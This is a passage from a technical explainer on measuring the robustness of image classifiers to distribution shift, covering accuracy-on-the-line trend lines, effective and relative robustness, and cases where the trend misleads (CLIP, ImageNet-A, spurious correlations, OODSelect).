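Between Fisher vectors, a method used on this task before neural networks, and AlexNet, the slope is 0.93, so the weaker model loses fewer points. From AlexNet upwards the slope is above one, so the drop shrinks as models improve. Roughly equal falls in log-odds should produce this pattern, because a given fall removes the most points when it straddles 50%, as AlexNet's does. PNASNet loses fewer points than AlexNet but has the largest fall in log-odds.

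A straight line in raw accuracy misses this bend. It predicts 18.8% for Fisher vectors, which scored 24.1%. The line is also unusable outside the range of accuracies it was fitted to. For CIFAR-10, it reaches zero at an original accuracy of 43%, although guessing would still score 10%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) made early use of this line to judge two classifiers trained on deliberately altered images. They scored 44% and 55% on the new pictures, more than the line predicts. Their original accuracies must therefore have been below 69% and 76%, the values at which the line predicts those scores. The line was fitted to models with original accuracies between 83% and 98%, so scoring above it is weak evidence that these two classifiers are robust.

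Log-odds straighten the curved trend, but the choice of scale still matters a little. If the curve fits well, a model above it is above it on any scale. However, the model's distance above the curve is measured in percentage points, and a two-point gain may be harder to achieve at 90% than at 60%.

### Why different models fall on one line

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Every picture has a difficulty, and difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Every classifier has a single skill level, and its chance of getting a picture right depends only on its skill minus the picture's difficulty. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, accuracy is then

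accuracy = Φ((skill − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

The inverse of Φ, called the probit, stretches scores near 0% and 100% much as log-odds do. On the probit scale, the accuracies on two test sets lie on a straight line, with

slope = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and intercept = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1)

where 1 stands for the original test set and 2 for the new one. Harder pictures push the line down, and a wider spread of difficulty flattens it. The classifiers in this model differ only in skill, and none has any special resistance to the shift, but their drops still differ. Recht and colleagues stress that the model is an illustration and may not be the true explanation.

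Their other experiments do support the idea that difficulty matters. They had asked workers to pick out the pictures that show a given object, and they made two further ImageNet test sets from pictures that more of the workers had selected. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original on the main new set. It was only 3.2 points below on a set with more widely selected pictures, and 2.1 points above on the set with the most widely selected ones. The accuracies followed a line on all three. (Whether the main set is harder for people too is a separate question, taken up later.)

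### 204 models and 213 test conditions

Taori and colleagues used the line as a standard for measuring robustness. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including natural shifts, which use unmodified pictures, and artificial shifts such as blur, noise and deliberate attacks. They describe 78 models as standard, 86 as using a method meant to improve robustness, and 30 as trained on much more data. These groups add up to 194, not 204. Only the standard models determine the line.

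The line fitted best on ImageNetV2, the new ImageNet test set from Recht and colleagues. Its r², the share of the variation in shifted scores that the line accounts for, rounded to 1.00. It was 0.95 on both ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes, and single frames from the video collection ImageNet-Vid-Robust. On frames from another video collection, YTBB-Robust, it was 0.83. Taori and colleagues suspect that YTBB-Robust's categories match ImageNet's poorly, and the two video test sets are also small, with 2,530 and 1,109 pictures. A single line doesn't fit the results on ImageNet-A, the set of pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong.

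Most of the methods meant to improve robustness did little on natural shifts between datasets. Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, most of those clearly above the ImageNetV2 line had been trained on extra data, and they weren't far above it. The table also shows two models trained on extra data that fell below the line and two standard models for comparison.

| Model | Extra training data | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
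|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet pictures in 11,000 classes | 76.18 | +2.09 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32x8d) | 1 billion Instagram pictures | 82.69 | +1.59 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 300 million pictures from Google | 88.32 | +1.11 |
| ResNet-101 | the same 300 million pictures | 79.20 | −0.23 |
| BiT-M R101x3 | ImageNet pictures in 21,841 classes | 84.78 | −1.35 |
| GoogLeNet | none | 69.78 | +1.01 |
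| Wide ResNet-101-2 | none | 78.85 | −0.87 |

EfficientNet-L2 dropped 7.5 points, 1.1 fewer than the 8.6 the line predicts. This is weak evidence of robustness, because GoogLeNet, a standard model, lies almost as far above the line, and with 10,000 test pictures, chance alone can move an accuracy by up to a point. The Instagram results are more convincing because the four models trained directly on Instagram pictures all lie between 1.3 and 1.6 points above the line.

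Effective robustness to artificial shifts was a poor predictor of effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Among the non-standard models, the correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions such as noise and blur, and −0.05 for adversarial attacks.

The largest advantage was on ImageNet-R, a test set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, where one model trained on extra data scored 29.1 points above the line. Taori and colleagues caution that the extra data may have contained renditions too. If so, the test was less of a shift for this model than for the standard ones, and the 29.1 points came partly from more relevant training.

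### More robust than expected, but less accurate than before

A model can rise above the line because its original accuracy has fallen. Taori and colleagues therefore also compare a modified model with the model it came from. They call the difference relative robustness, τ. If *s* is the shifted score without the modification and *s′* the score with it,

τ = s′ − s

(Despite the similar name, this is not the relative drop.)

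The two measures disagree most clearly on adversarial training, which trains a model on pictures altered slightly to mislead it. One test used short video sequences from ImageNet-Vid-Robust. The model classifies one frame for the original score. For the shifted score, it must also classify up to 20 similar neighbouring frames, and a single mistake counts as a failure.

On this test, adversarially trained models scored 6.7 points above the line on average. The adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, which can be compared with an ordinary ResNet-50, averaged 4.3 points above the line. But their relative robustness averaged −8.5 points, so replacing the ordinary ResNet-50 with one of them would, on average, cause 8.5 more failures per hundred sequences.

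A model's score under shift is its predicted score plus its effective robustness. Relative robustness is therefore the change in effective robustness plus the change in the predicted score. If the ordinary ResNet-50 lay on the trend line, adversarial training raised the shifted score by 4.3 points through resistance to the shift but lowered it by about 12.8 points by reducing accuracy on the original data, so the score fell overall.

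Other methods improved both measures, at least on one test. On single frames from YTBB-Robust, training ResNet-50 on heavily compressed pictures gave an effective robustness of +5.4 points and a relative robustness of +6.3. Training on black-and-white pictures gave +6.9 and +1.8. The model trained on black-and-white pictures is further above the trend line, but the one trained on compressed pictures gets more frames right. Neither gain carried over to ImageNetV2, where the two models' effective robustness was +0.5 and −0.2.

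### What moves a model along the line

The ImageNet results alone don't show whether the line holds for other datasets. Miller, Taori and colleagues tested this in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) by training more than 3,000 models. They used the probit scale and measured the fit with R², where 1 is again a perfect line.

| Original data | Shifted data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a second replication | 0.997 |
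| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, pictures from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same pictures with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite pictures, 2002–2013 | satellite pictures, 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Computer-generated objects | new lighting and textures | 0.975 |
| Camera-trap pictures | new cameras, models pre-trained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| Camera-trap pictures | new cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |

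On CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues deliberately made some models weaker. They tested networks after every pass through the training data, including the early ones, and trained others on as little as 1% of the pictures. They also varied network size and training settings. The models moved along the line and stayed close to it, with an R² of 0.99. Much older methods, such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by finding the most similar training pictures, lay on the same line as modern networks.

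A half-trained network has a different drop from the finished one, and the trend line predicts the difference from accuracy on the original test set alone. Where the line's slope in raw accuracy is below one, an engineer could shrink the drop just by stopping training early, so a smaller drop can mean only that the system is weaker.

The line was much less useful for camera traps. Its R² of 0.536 leaves almost half of the variation among models trained from scratch unexplained, so a park agency could not rely on it to predict accuracy at new cameras. Models pre-trained on ImageNet followed a different line for camera traps, but pre-training made no such difference for CIFAR-10.2 or the satellite pictures. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's more varied viewpoints may help with new camera positions but not with satellite pictures, which are all taken from above.

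On Camelyon17, which tests whether models can detect tumour tissue in slides from a new hospital, accuracy on the original and new slides did not follow a precise linear trend. Models with 95% accuracy on the original slides scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on the new ones. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the spread.

Miller and colleagues also give a mathematical example in which a line must appear. There are two classes, and each forms a round cloud of points in a space with many dimensions. The clouds have centres μ and −μ and spread σ. The shift multiplies the centres by α, moves them by a distance β in a random direction, and multiplies the spread by γ. For a linear classifier, which separates the classes with a flat boundary, the accuracies then satisfy

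probit(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α / γ) × probit(original accuracy)

The random movement has little effect because, with many dimensions, a random direction is almost certainly close to perpendicular to the direction the classifier uses. With the simulation's values of α = 0.7 and γ = 1, the formula lowers one classifier's accuracy from 90% to 81.5% and another's from 70% to 64.3%, and it leaves a classifier that guesses at 50%. The 70% classifier loses 5.7 points, compared with 8.5 for the 90% classifier, although neither has any special resistance to the shift.

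The example also indicates when the line should fail. The approximation requires the classifier to be independent of the direction of the shift, which may not hold if the pre-training data contain information about the shift. It also requires the cloud to keep its shape. Miller and colleagues tested this second condition by adding noise to CIFAR-10 pictures. R² was only 0.44 when the noise was equally strong in every direction, but 0.93 when the noise varied in the same pattern as the pictures. These results agree with the theory, but the theory covers only linear classifiers and simple artificial data, and it does not explain why the fog produced such a tight line.

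### Stronger defences that lose more

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied the method to adversarial robustness in *OODRobustBench*. They scored each model by the share of pictures it still classified correctly after an attacker had altered them slightly. Nearly all of their 706 models had been trained to withstand such attacks. The shifted tests used either new kinds of pictures or new kinds of attack.

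Li and colleagues found that the models with the highest original scores lost the most. The table shows four of their CIFAR-10 models, with drops calculated from the published scores.

| Training method | Original (%) | New pictures (%) | New attacks (%) | Average shifted (%) | Drop (points) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM | 70.7 | 44.4 | 35.8 | 40.1 | 30.6 | 43% |
| HE | 53.8 | 32.4 | 46.2 | 39.3 | 14.5 | 27% |
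| FAT | 53.6 | 32.9 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 21.2 | 40% |
| FBF | 43.3 | 25.3 | 24.8 | 25.0 | 18.3 | 42% |

From FBF to BDM, the original score rises by 27.4 points and the shifted score by 15.1, a slope of 0.55. Each additional point on the original test therefore adds 0.45 points to the drop, which accounts for the whole difference between the two models' drops. Two models always lie on a line, so the lines Li and colleagues fitted across many models are better evidence. Extended to a perfect original score, these lines predict 66% on new pictures and 52% under new attacks. The drops would then be 34 and 48 points, larger than BDM's, so the slopes stay below one. The prediction for new pictures is more reliable because the fit was tight for most kinds of new pictures but poor for several kinds of attack.

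A slope below one therefore accounts for the finding, but it describes the pattern without explaining it. One possible reason is that the shifts reduce every model's score by about the same proportion, since BDM loses 43% and FBF loses 42%. The relative drop is a more sensible measure here than on a multiple-choice test, because an attacker can push a score to zero and guessing doesn't guarantee a minimum score. In log-odds, BDM still falls further, by 1.28 against 0.83 for FBF. Li and colleagues' description of diminishing returns is accurate for the slope, but it doesn't show that BDM resists the shifts less than a model with its original score should.

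HE starts level with FAT but scores 6.9 points more on the shifted tests, so a lower starting score can't explain its smaller drop. All of its advantage comes from the new attacks, where it leads by 14.4 points, while on new pictures it is half a point behind. Li and colleagues' version of effective robustness uses a line fitted to raw scores, and HE's training method came out 16.2 points above that line under new attacks.

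### From a position above the line to a cause

A survey of many models can remove one confounder, original accuracy. If HE beats FAT under distribution shift when both have the same original accuracy, the gap must come from something other than general skill at the task. But the models also differ in many other ways, and the survey cannot show which of these matters.

Taori and colleagues found that extra training data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts. But EfficientNet-L2 and ResNet-101 were trained on the same 300 million images, and only EfficientNet-L2 was above the ImageNetV2 line. The two models have different architectures, and EfficientNet-L2 was also trained partly on labels produced by another model. Either difference, or both, could explain the result.

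Taori and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of dataset size by training on smaller and smaller subsets of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second of it. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change, nor did it change when they used fewer classes. Within this range, more data alone therefore did not improve effective robustness. The variety of the extra data might matter more, or more data might help only beyond the size of ImageNet.

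The same problem arises in recent work on robots, which compares far fewer models. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) introduces DILL, a training method for robot controllers. Under visual changes, such as a moved camera or a noisy image, DILL's success rate fell by 12.5 points on average, compared with 37.6 for OpenVLA-OFT and 52.3 for UniVLA. The other two had higher original scores, so the drops alone don't rule out that DILL fell less only because it started lower.

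Even without a trend line, the scores rule out the possibility that DILL's drop is smaller only because DILL is a weaker system. DILL succeeded in 68.4% to 70.0% of attempts in each of the four categories of visual change. Even if its two rivals had started with perfect scores, their drops would have left them at 62.4% and 47.7% on average. DILL therefore starts behind both rivals and finishes ahead of them, so it would have higher effective robustness under any rising trend line. This holds only for the average, because OpenVLA-OFT did better than DILL when the background or lighting changed. Without a trend line through many ordinary controllers, it is also still unknown whether DILL is unusually robust or its rivals are unusually fragile.

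DILL's training included altered images, which alone could have produced its advantage. To check this, its developers trained a basic controller on the same altered images with the usual objective of imitating recorded actions. DILL did better than this controller in all four categories, so the altered images do not fully explain its results.

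## When the trend across models gives the wrong answer

Effective robustness is the gap between a model's score on shifted data and the score that the trend line predicts, so a misleading line makes the measure misleading too. This can happen when the models learned from different data, or when someone chose the shifted pictures using one model's mistakes. It can also happen when original accuracy is a poor predictor of shifted accuracy, or when an average combines groups of pictures that follow different trends.

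### Models that learned from different data

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, learns from pictures and their captions. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with a short text for each class and picks the best match, so it can be tested on ImageNet without being trained on it. Researchers plotted CLIP alongside ImageNet models and found it far above the trend line.

*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) traces most of CLIP's advantage to the choice of original test set. The ImageNet test resembles the training data of models trained on ImageNet, but it is already a mild shift for CLIP, so CLIP scores lower on it than on pictures like its own training data. The trend line then predicts a low score for CLIP on the shifted test, and CLIP beats that prediction.

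To show this, Shi and colleagues compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned pictures. Some of the ImageNet models were also CLIP models, trained on captions made from the class names. The shifted test set was ImageNetV2. They built a second original test set by automatically matching YFCC captions to ImageNet class names and holding out a balanced sample.

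Models trained on YFCC generally scored higher on ImageNetV2 than models trained on ImageNet with the same ImageNet accuracy, but mostly scored lower than those with the same YFCC accuracy. Both comparisons used the same models and the same ImageNetV2 scores, and each group looked robust when models were matched by accuracy on the dataset it was not trained on.

Their solution is to predict the shifted score from both original scores. With *x* for accuracy on ImageNet and *y* for accuracy on the YFCC test set, the prediction β(*x*, *y*) satisfies

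log-odds of β(x, y) = w₁ × log-odds of x + w₂ × log-odds of y + b

Effective robustness is again the actual shifted score minus the prediction.

A regression across many models estimates w₁, w₂ and b, which define a plane instead of a trend line. Shi and colleagues fitted the plane to 103 models, including 54 they added that were trained on mixtures of the two datasets.

Suppose w₁ and w₂ are both 0.5 and b is −0.4. Model P, trained on ImageNet, scores 70% on ImageNet and 50% on YFCC. Model Q, trained on YFCC, scores 50% on ImageNet and 70% on YFCC. The plane predicts 50.6% on the shifted data for both models. Suppose both score exactly that. Relative to their ImageNet scores, P drops by 19.4 points and Q gains 0.6. Relative to their YFCC scores, the results are reversed. Neither model has any effective robustness when both original scores are taken into account, because each scores exactly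 what the plane predicts.

The apparent gains shrank in much the same way in the real data. The table gives effective robustness, in points, averaged over four shifted test sets (ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch). The second comparison uses CLIP models trained on 15 million captioned pictures from another collection, LAION.

| Comparison | Training data | Models | Predicted from ImageNet alone | Predicted from both test sets |
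|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | 36 | −1.57 | +0.07 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | YFCC | 13 | +2.59 | +0.77 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | 37 | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| ImageNet and LAION | LAION | 14 | +5.96 | 0.00 |

The YFCC models' lead over the ImageNet models fell from 4.2 points to 0.7, and the LAION models' lead fell from 11 points to almost nothing. Similarly, on the smaller images of CIFAR-10.2, ImageNet models seemed to have 3.9 points of effective robustness when CIFAR-10 was the only original test set, but 0.6 when ImageNet was included as well.

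A second predictor can never worsen the fit for the models used in the regression, so models left out of it are a better test. On average, ready-made CLIP models trained on LAION scored 22.6 points above the prediction from ImageNet alone and 1.3 points above the prediction from both test sets. The 1.3-point average includes a 7.5-point difference on ImageNet-R, so the two predictors do not explain everything. WiSE-FT, which averages a model's weights from before and after further training on ImageNet, still scored 4.7 points above the prediction from both test sets when it started from CLIP models trained on LAION. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about WiSE-FT, because it is unclear what counts as the training data of an averaged model.

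The plane also shows only that these models do about as well as their two original scores predict, which doesn't make LAION a poor choice for someone who needs to classify sketches. If LAION contains many drawings, training on it may really help a model to recognise sketches, and a test set taken from LAION measures part of that ability. Holding LAION accuracy fixed then removes part of a real benefit. The variety of the data does seem to matter, since *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that CLIP trained on a single kind of picture falls to about the level of ImageNet models.

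The method requires knowing every model's training data, which companies often keep private. It also assumes that the original test sets resemble each other more than they resemble the shifted data.

### Pictures that one model got wrong

Shi and colleagues left ImageNet-A out of their study because its creators had removed every picture that ResNet-50 got right, so ResNet-50 scores zero on it. Among ordinary models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet-A barely changes as ImageNet accuracy rises. Above ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy, it climbs steeply.

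Filtering of this kind can give equally accurate models different scores. Suppose a reference model misclassifies 24% of a set of pictures, and someone collects exactly those pictures. Another model that also misclassifies 24% of the full set would score 25% on the collection if it shares three quarters of the reference model's mistakes, and 50% if it shares half. The scores differ because of the overlap in mistakes, but the difference would look like robustness on a trend line.

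Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, tested an unusual model on ImageNet-A. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. Their Diffusion Classifier turns it into a classifier in four steps:

1. Add random noise to the test picture.
2. Have the diffusion model predict the noise once for every possible class, each time on the assumption that the picture belongs to that class.
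3. Repeat this with different amounts of noise, using the same noise for every class.
4. Choose the class with the smallest average prediction error.

The diffusion model had learned only from ImageNet, as had the ordinary classifiers in the table. (ViT models are transformers, a different design from the ResNets.)

| Model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
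| ResNet-18 | 70.3 | 1.1 | 57.3 | 27.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 0.0 | 63.2 | 36.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.7 | 4.7 | 65.5 | 39.1 |
| ViT-L/32 | 77.9 | 11.9 | 64.4 | 32.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | 80.4 | 16.7 | 67.5 | 36.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.2 | 20.8 | 69.6 | 39.9 |
| Diffusion Classifier | 79.1 | 30.2 | 66.7 | 33.9 |

On ImageNet-A, the Diffusion Classifier scored 15 to 25 points above the bent trend line, depending on the image resolution. Li and colleagues believe it is the first method to achieve significant effective robustness without extra training data. But they found no such advantage on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Its 66.7% accuracy on ImageNetV2 is within a point of a straight line between ViT-L/32 and ViT-L/16. On ObjectNet it does worse than ResNet-50, which is less accurate on ImageNet.

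Li and colleagues suggest that the Diffusion Classifier may do well on ImageNet-A because its mistakes resemble ResNet-50's less than other models' mistakes do. The ordinary classifiers in the table fit this explanation. ResNet-101 and ViT-L/32 are almost level on ImageNet, but ViT-L/32 leads by 7.2 points on ImageNet-A, while ResNet-101 leads by 7.0 points on ObjectNet. ResNet-101 is a close relative of ResNet-50, and ImageNet-A is the only one of these test sets whose images were selected using ResNet-50. A comparison of two models can't prove the explanation, because transformers might also do better on these images for other reasons.

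The Diffusion Classifier recognises many pictures that the other models get wrong, and it would be useful to someone with pictures like those in ImageNet-A. But it is doubtful that this result extends to robustness in general. In *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025), a diffusion classifier did worse than ordinary ones. Dünkel and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures of ImageNet classes, increased a disturbance such as snow in steps, and removed pictures that no longer showed the right object. Diffusion classifiers need a lot of computing time, so the comparison covers only snow and cartoon style, on about 12,000 pictures. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.6 points for the diffusion classifier, 7 for a transformer trained in the ordinary way, and 5 for a transformer that had first learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures.

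These drops are not corrected for original accuracy. On real ImageNet pictures, the diffusion classifier is slightly less accurate than ViT-B/16, the architecture both transformers use. If the same is true on the generated pictures, a higher starting score can't explain its larger drop. The results show that the large advantage on ImageNet-A doesn't carry over to every shift, but they cover only two kinds of disturbance in generated pictures, which is too little evidence to call diffusion classifiers fragile.

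### When original accuracy predicts little

For some shifts, no single line describes the relationship between original and shifted accuracy well. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022), Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks and used 172 pairs of original and shifted datasets. The two accuracies tended to rise together, but the relationship depended heavily on the datasets and was often more complicated than a line.

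A model's distance from the trend line is less remarkable when the line fits loosely. If ordinary models' scores under shift have a standard deviation of 10 points, they typically fall about 10 × √(1 − R²) points from the line. That is 1 point when R² is 0.99, but 6.8 points when R² is 0.536, the value Miller and colleagues found for camera-trap models trained from scratch. A model 5 points above the line would be exceptional in the first case and ordinary in the second.

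The fit can vary between shifts even for the same models. Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022), in *Models Out Of Line*, studied CIFAR-10 networks after pruning, which removes part of a network's weights. They used three network designs, removed between 50% and 95% of the weights, and fitted a separate line for each design. Original accuracy often strongly predicted accuracy on the replicated test set and under changes that affect a whole picture smoothly, such as brightness. The trend did not hold for pixelation and noise, which alter fine detail. With one family of pruning methods, the correlation for fine-detail corruptions could be negative, so networks with higher original accuracy tended to do worse on the corrupted pictures.

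A negative correlation can arise when models rely on a shortcut. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of training pictures in which cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. A classifier could learn to recognise the grass instead of the cow. Researchers call an unreliable association like this a spurious correlation.

A shift's effect on the trend line depends on how much it changes the association between background and animal. Suppose the background matches the animal in 90% of the original pictures. One classifier uses only the background, and another uses only the animal's shape, which it identifies correctly 80% of the time in any surroundings.

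| Classifier | Original (%) | Mild shift, background matches in 85% | Reversal, background matches in 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 90 | 85 | 10 |
| Shape only | 80 | 80 | 80 |

After the reversal, the classifier with the higher original score has the lower shifted score. If other models mix the two strategies in different proportions, they form a downward-sloping line. A model exactly on that line has no effective robustness by definition, but using it in place of a model with a lower original score may lead to many more mistakes on the shifted data. On such a line, the weaker system's smaller drop reflects better performance under the shift.

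The mild shift is harder to interpret. The shape classifier's accuracy doesn't fall at all, and wouldn't fall if the shortcut were reversed, but it is lower than the other classifier's on both tests. A straight line through the two classifiers' scores slopes upwards, and because both lie on it, neither has any effective robustness. The classifier that doesn't use the shortcut can therefore be identified from the accuracy drops but not from the trend line.

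Whether a survey finds a negative trend also depends on which models it includes. Networks that differ mainly in size or training time may all rely on the background to a similar degree, so their scores would differ mostly because of general skill. Teney and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, tested a more diverse selection of models and found weak or negative relationships between the two kinds of performance on some real datasets, though not all. A positive trend is therefore still a reasonable first expectation, but a survey of similar models can't rule out a negative one.

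### A tight line over a mixed test set

A close fit creates a different problem if the benchmark contains only mild shifts. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that many popular benchmarks cannot show the benefit of avoiding shortcuts, because the shortcuts still work on their shifted data. Three of the same researchers wrote in an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, that a suitable test needs an unreliable association that either reverses on the shifted data or becomes much weaker relative to the noise.

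Salaudeen and colleagues give conditions under which original and shifted accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation. They conclude that most leading benchmarks don't effectively test robustness to spurious correlations, because the two accuracies are strongly correlated on those benchmarks. But a weak correlation doesn't make a benchmark suitable, since a small test set or bad labels can also weaken the correlation.

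A benchmark that fails this test may still be useful where the association holds, such as in a park whose new cameras resemble those in the benchmark. Using it to predict performance in a place where the association reverses is misleading.

The reversal may also be present in part of the shifted data and disappear in the average. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such parts with a method they call OODSelect. They trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset and recorded which shifted items each one got right. An optimiser then gave every item a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and adjusted the weights to minimise

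correlation(original accuracy, weighted shifted accuracy) + λ × (S − sum of the weights)²

Here *S* is the number of items to select, and λ controls how strictly the optimiser enforces that number. To check the result, Salaudeen and colleagues measured the correlation again with models they had not used in the selection.

In Terra Incognita, a dataset of camera-trap pictures, models were trained on pictures from three places and tested for shifted accuracy on pictures from a fourth. Across models, the correlation between original and shifted accuracy was 0.89 on all 6,122 shifted pictures, but −0.77 on a selected 1,000 of these. The selected pictures included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the rest looked more like the training data, with bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight.

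The table lists the largest selection for each dataset that still had a clearly negative correlation, which Salaudeen and colleagues define as −0.3 or lower. (The shares are calculated from the two columns before them.)

| Dataset | Shifted items | Largest negative selection | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
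| Camelyon17 tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, photographs from another collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17 tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, new camera | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The reversal is most striking for the chest X-rays, where the correlation was 0.86 on the full set and −0.60 on the selected 55,000 X-rays. The overall score is an average weighted by the number of X-rays, so for every point that better models lose on the selected ones, they must gain more than 3.3 points on the remaining 16,433 for their overall score to rise. The correlation of −0.60 measures how consistently accuracy declines on the selected X-rays, but not how many points better models lose.

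One objection is that a search through so many possible selections will always find one with a negative correlation. Salaudeen and colleagues found that random selections of the same sizes kept the positive correlation. The pictures that models misclassified most often had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't produce the pattern. The result also held, though less strongly, when the models used to select the pictures and the models used to check the result came from different design families. The selected X-rays also differed from the full set in medically meaningful ways. For example, a group of conditions affecting the lining around the lungs appeared in 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of the full set.

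These checks test new models on the same pictures. Finding the same decline on new pictures with the same characteristics would be stronger evidence, because it would show that the decline occurs on that kind of picture and not only on the ones the optimiser chose.

Wrong labels could also produce a negative correlation. On a mislabelled X-ray, a better model is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong. The check with the most misclassified pictures doesn't settle this, because a picture that almost every model gets wrong can't separate good models from bad ones. Another result is evidence that wrong labels aren't the whole explanation. Models trained on captioned pictures, without specific training for these tasks, showed positive correlations on the selected pictures, including 0.94 on the X-rays. If the labels were mostly wrong, better models of this kind should have failed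 more often too. This evidence is indirect, since these models may have seen all the pictures in training or none of them.

Salaudeen and colleagues also discuss the view that an association isn't spurious if it helps on the shifted set as a whole. That is a fair description of the average score, but a hospital with many patients from the selected group would still do better with a model other than the one ranked highest overall.

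### Checks before trusting a distance from the line

- **Training data.** If the models learned from different datasets, repeat the comparison with an original test set for each. Where the verdict reverses, use the plane. If the training data are secret, compare the shifted scores directly and leave effective robustness out of it.
- **Choice of shifted items.** Find out whether a model helped to select them. If it did, look for the same advantage on a test set that nobody filtered in this way.
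- **Fit.** Plot the ordinary models before fitting anything, and look for bends and downward slopes. Then compare the new model's distance with the scatter of ordinary models at similar original accuracy. Shi and colleagues suggest setting a minimum quality of fit, below which their method shouldn't be used.
- **Range of models.** Refit the line with one design family left out at a time. To decide how many models were enough, Salaudeen and colleagues required that one more should change the correlation by less than 1%. That took 1,010 models for VLCS and 610 for Camelyon17, so a line through a dozen models may move a good deal when someone adds another.
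- **Groups and severity.** Fit separate lines for groups that the data already record, such as hospital, diagnosis or time of day. Do the same for strong and weak versions of the shift. In CNS-Bench, an ordinary transformer did better than its rivals under a light painting effect and worse under a heavy one.

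## Experiments that change a system's accuracy and track the drop

Researchers can change one system's accuracy by stopping its training early, training it on fewer examples or training it further, and then measure the drop again. A trend line, by contrast, compares a system with others that differ from it in many ways.

The difference between two systems' drops is the sum of two gaps:

B's drop − A's drop = (B's original score − A's original score) + (A's shifted score − B's shifted score)

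Of the hypothetical models, A falls from 80% to 75% and B falls from 90% to 76%. B's drop is 9 points larger because B starts 10 points higher but ends only 1 point higher, so A's smaller drop comes entirely from its lower original score. A might still be more than a weaker version of B. A researcher could test this by stopping B's training when it reaches 80% on the original data. If B then scores 75% on the shifted data, A's starting score explains its small drop. If B scores only 68%, A has some other advantage. The researcher could also train A further until it reaches 90% and see whether it beats B's 76%, though this test can give a different answer from the first.

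### Pre-trained models during fine-tuning

Many models learn first from a large general dataset (pre-training) and then from data for the task at hand (fine-tuning). In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) tested image classifiers after every pass through the fine-tuning data. Some were pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Others were pre-trained on JFT, Google's collection of 300 million pictures, and fine-tuned on ImageNet. For comparison, they also trained models from random starting weights.

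The models trained from scratch never rose significantly above the trend line. The pre-trained models were furthest above it partway through fine-tuning, then fell back towards it even while their accuracy on both the original and the shifted test sets was still rising. Their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was gone by the end of fine-tuning, although one model kept some on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. The pattern was the same with other learning rates and when only the last layer was fine-tuned.

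The table shows this for invented models, using the line Andreassen and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2 (log-odds of shifted accuracy = 0.9225 × log-odds of original accuracy − 0.4896).

| Model | Original (%) | Shifted (%) | Drop (points) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, partway through fine-tuning | 70.0 | 61.0 | 9.0 | +3.8 |
| Trained from scratch, stopped early | 70.0 | 57.2 | 12.8 | 0 |
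| Pre-trained, fully fine-tuned | 85.0 | 75.2 | 9.8 | 0 |

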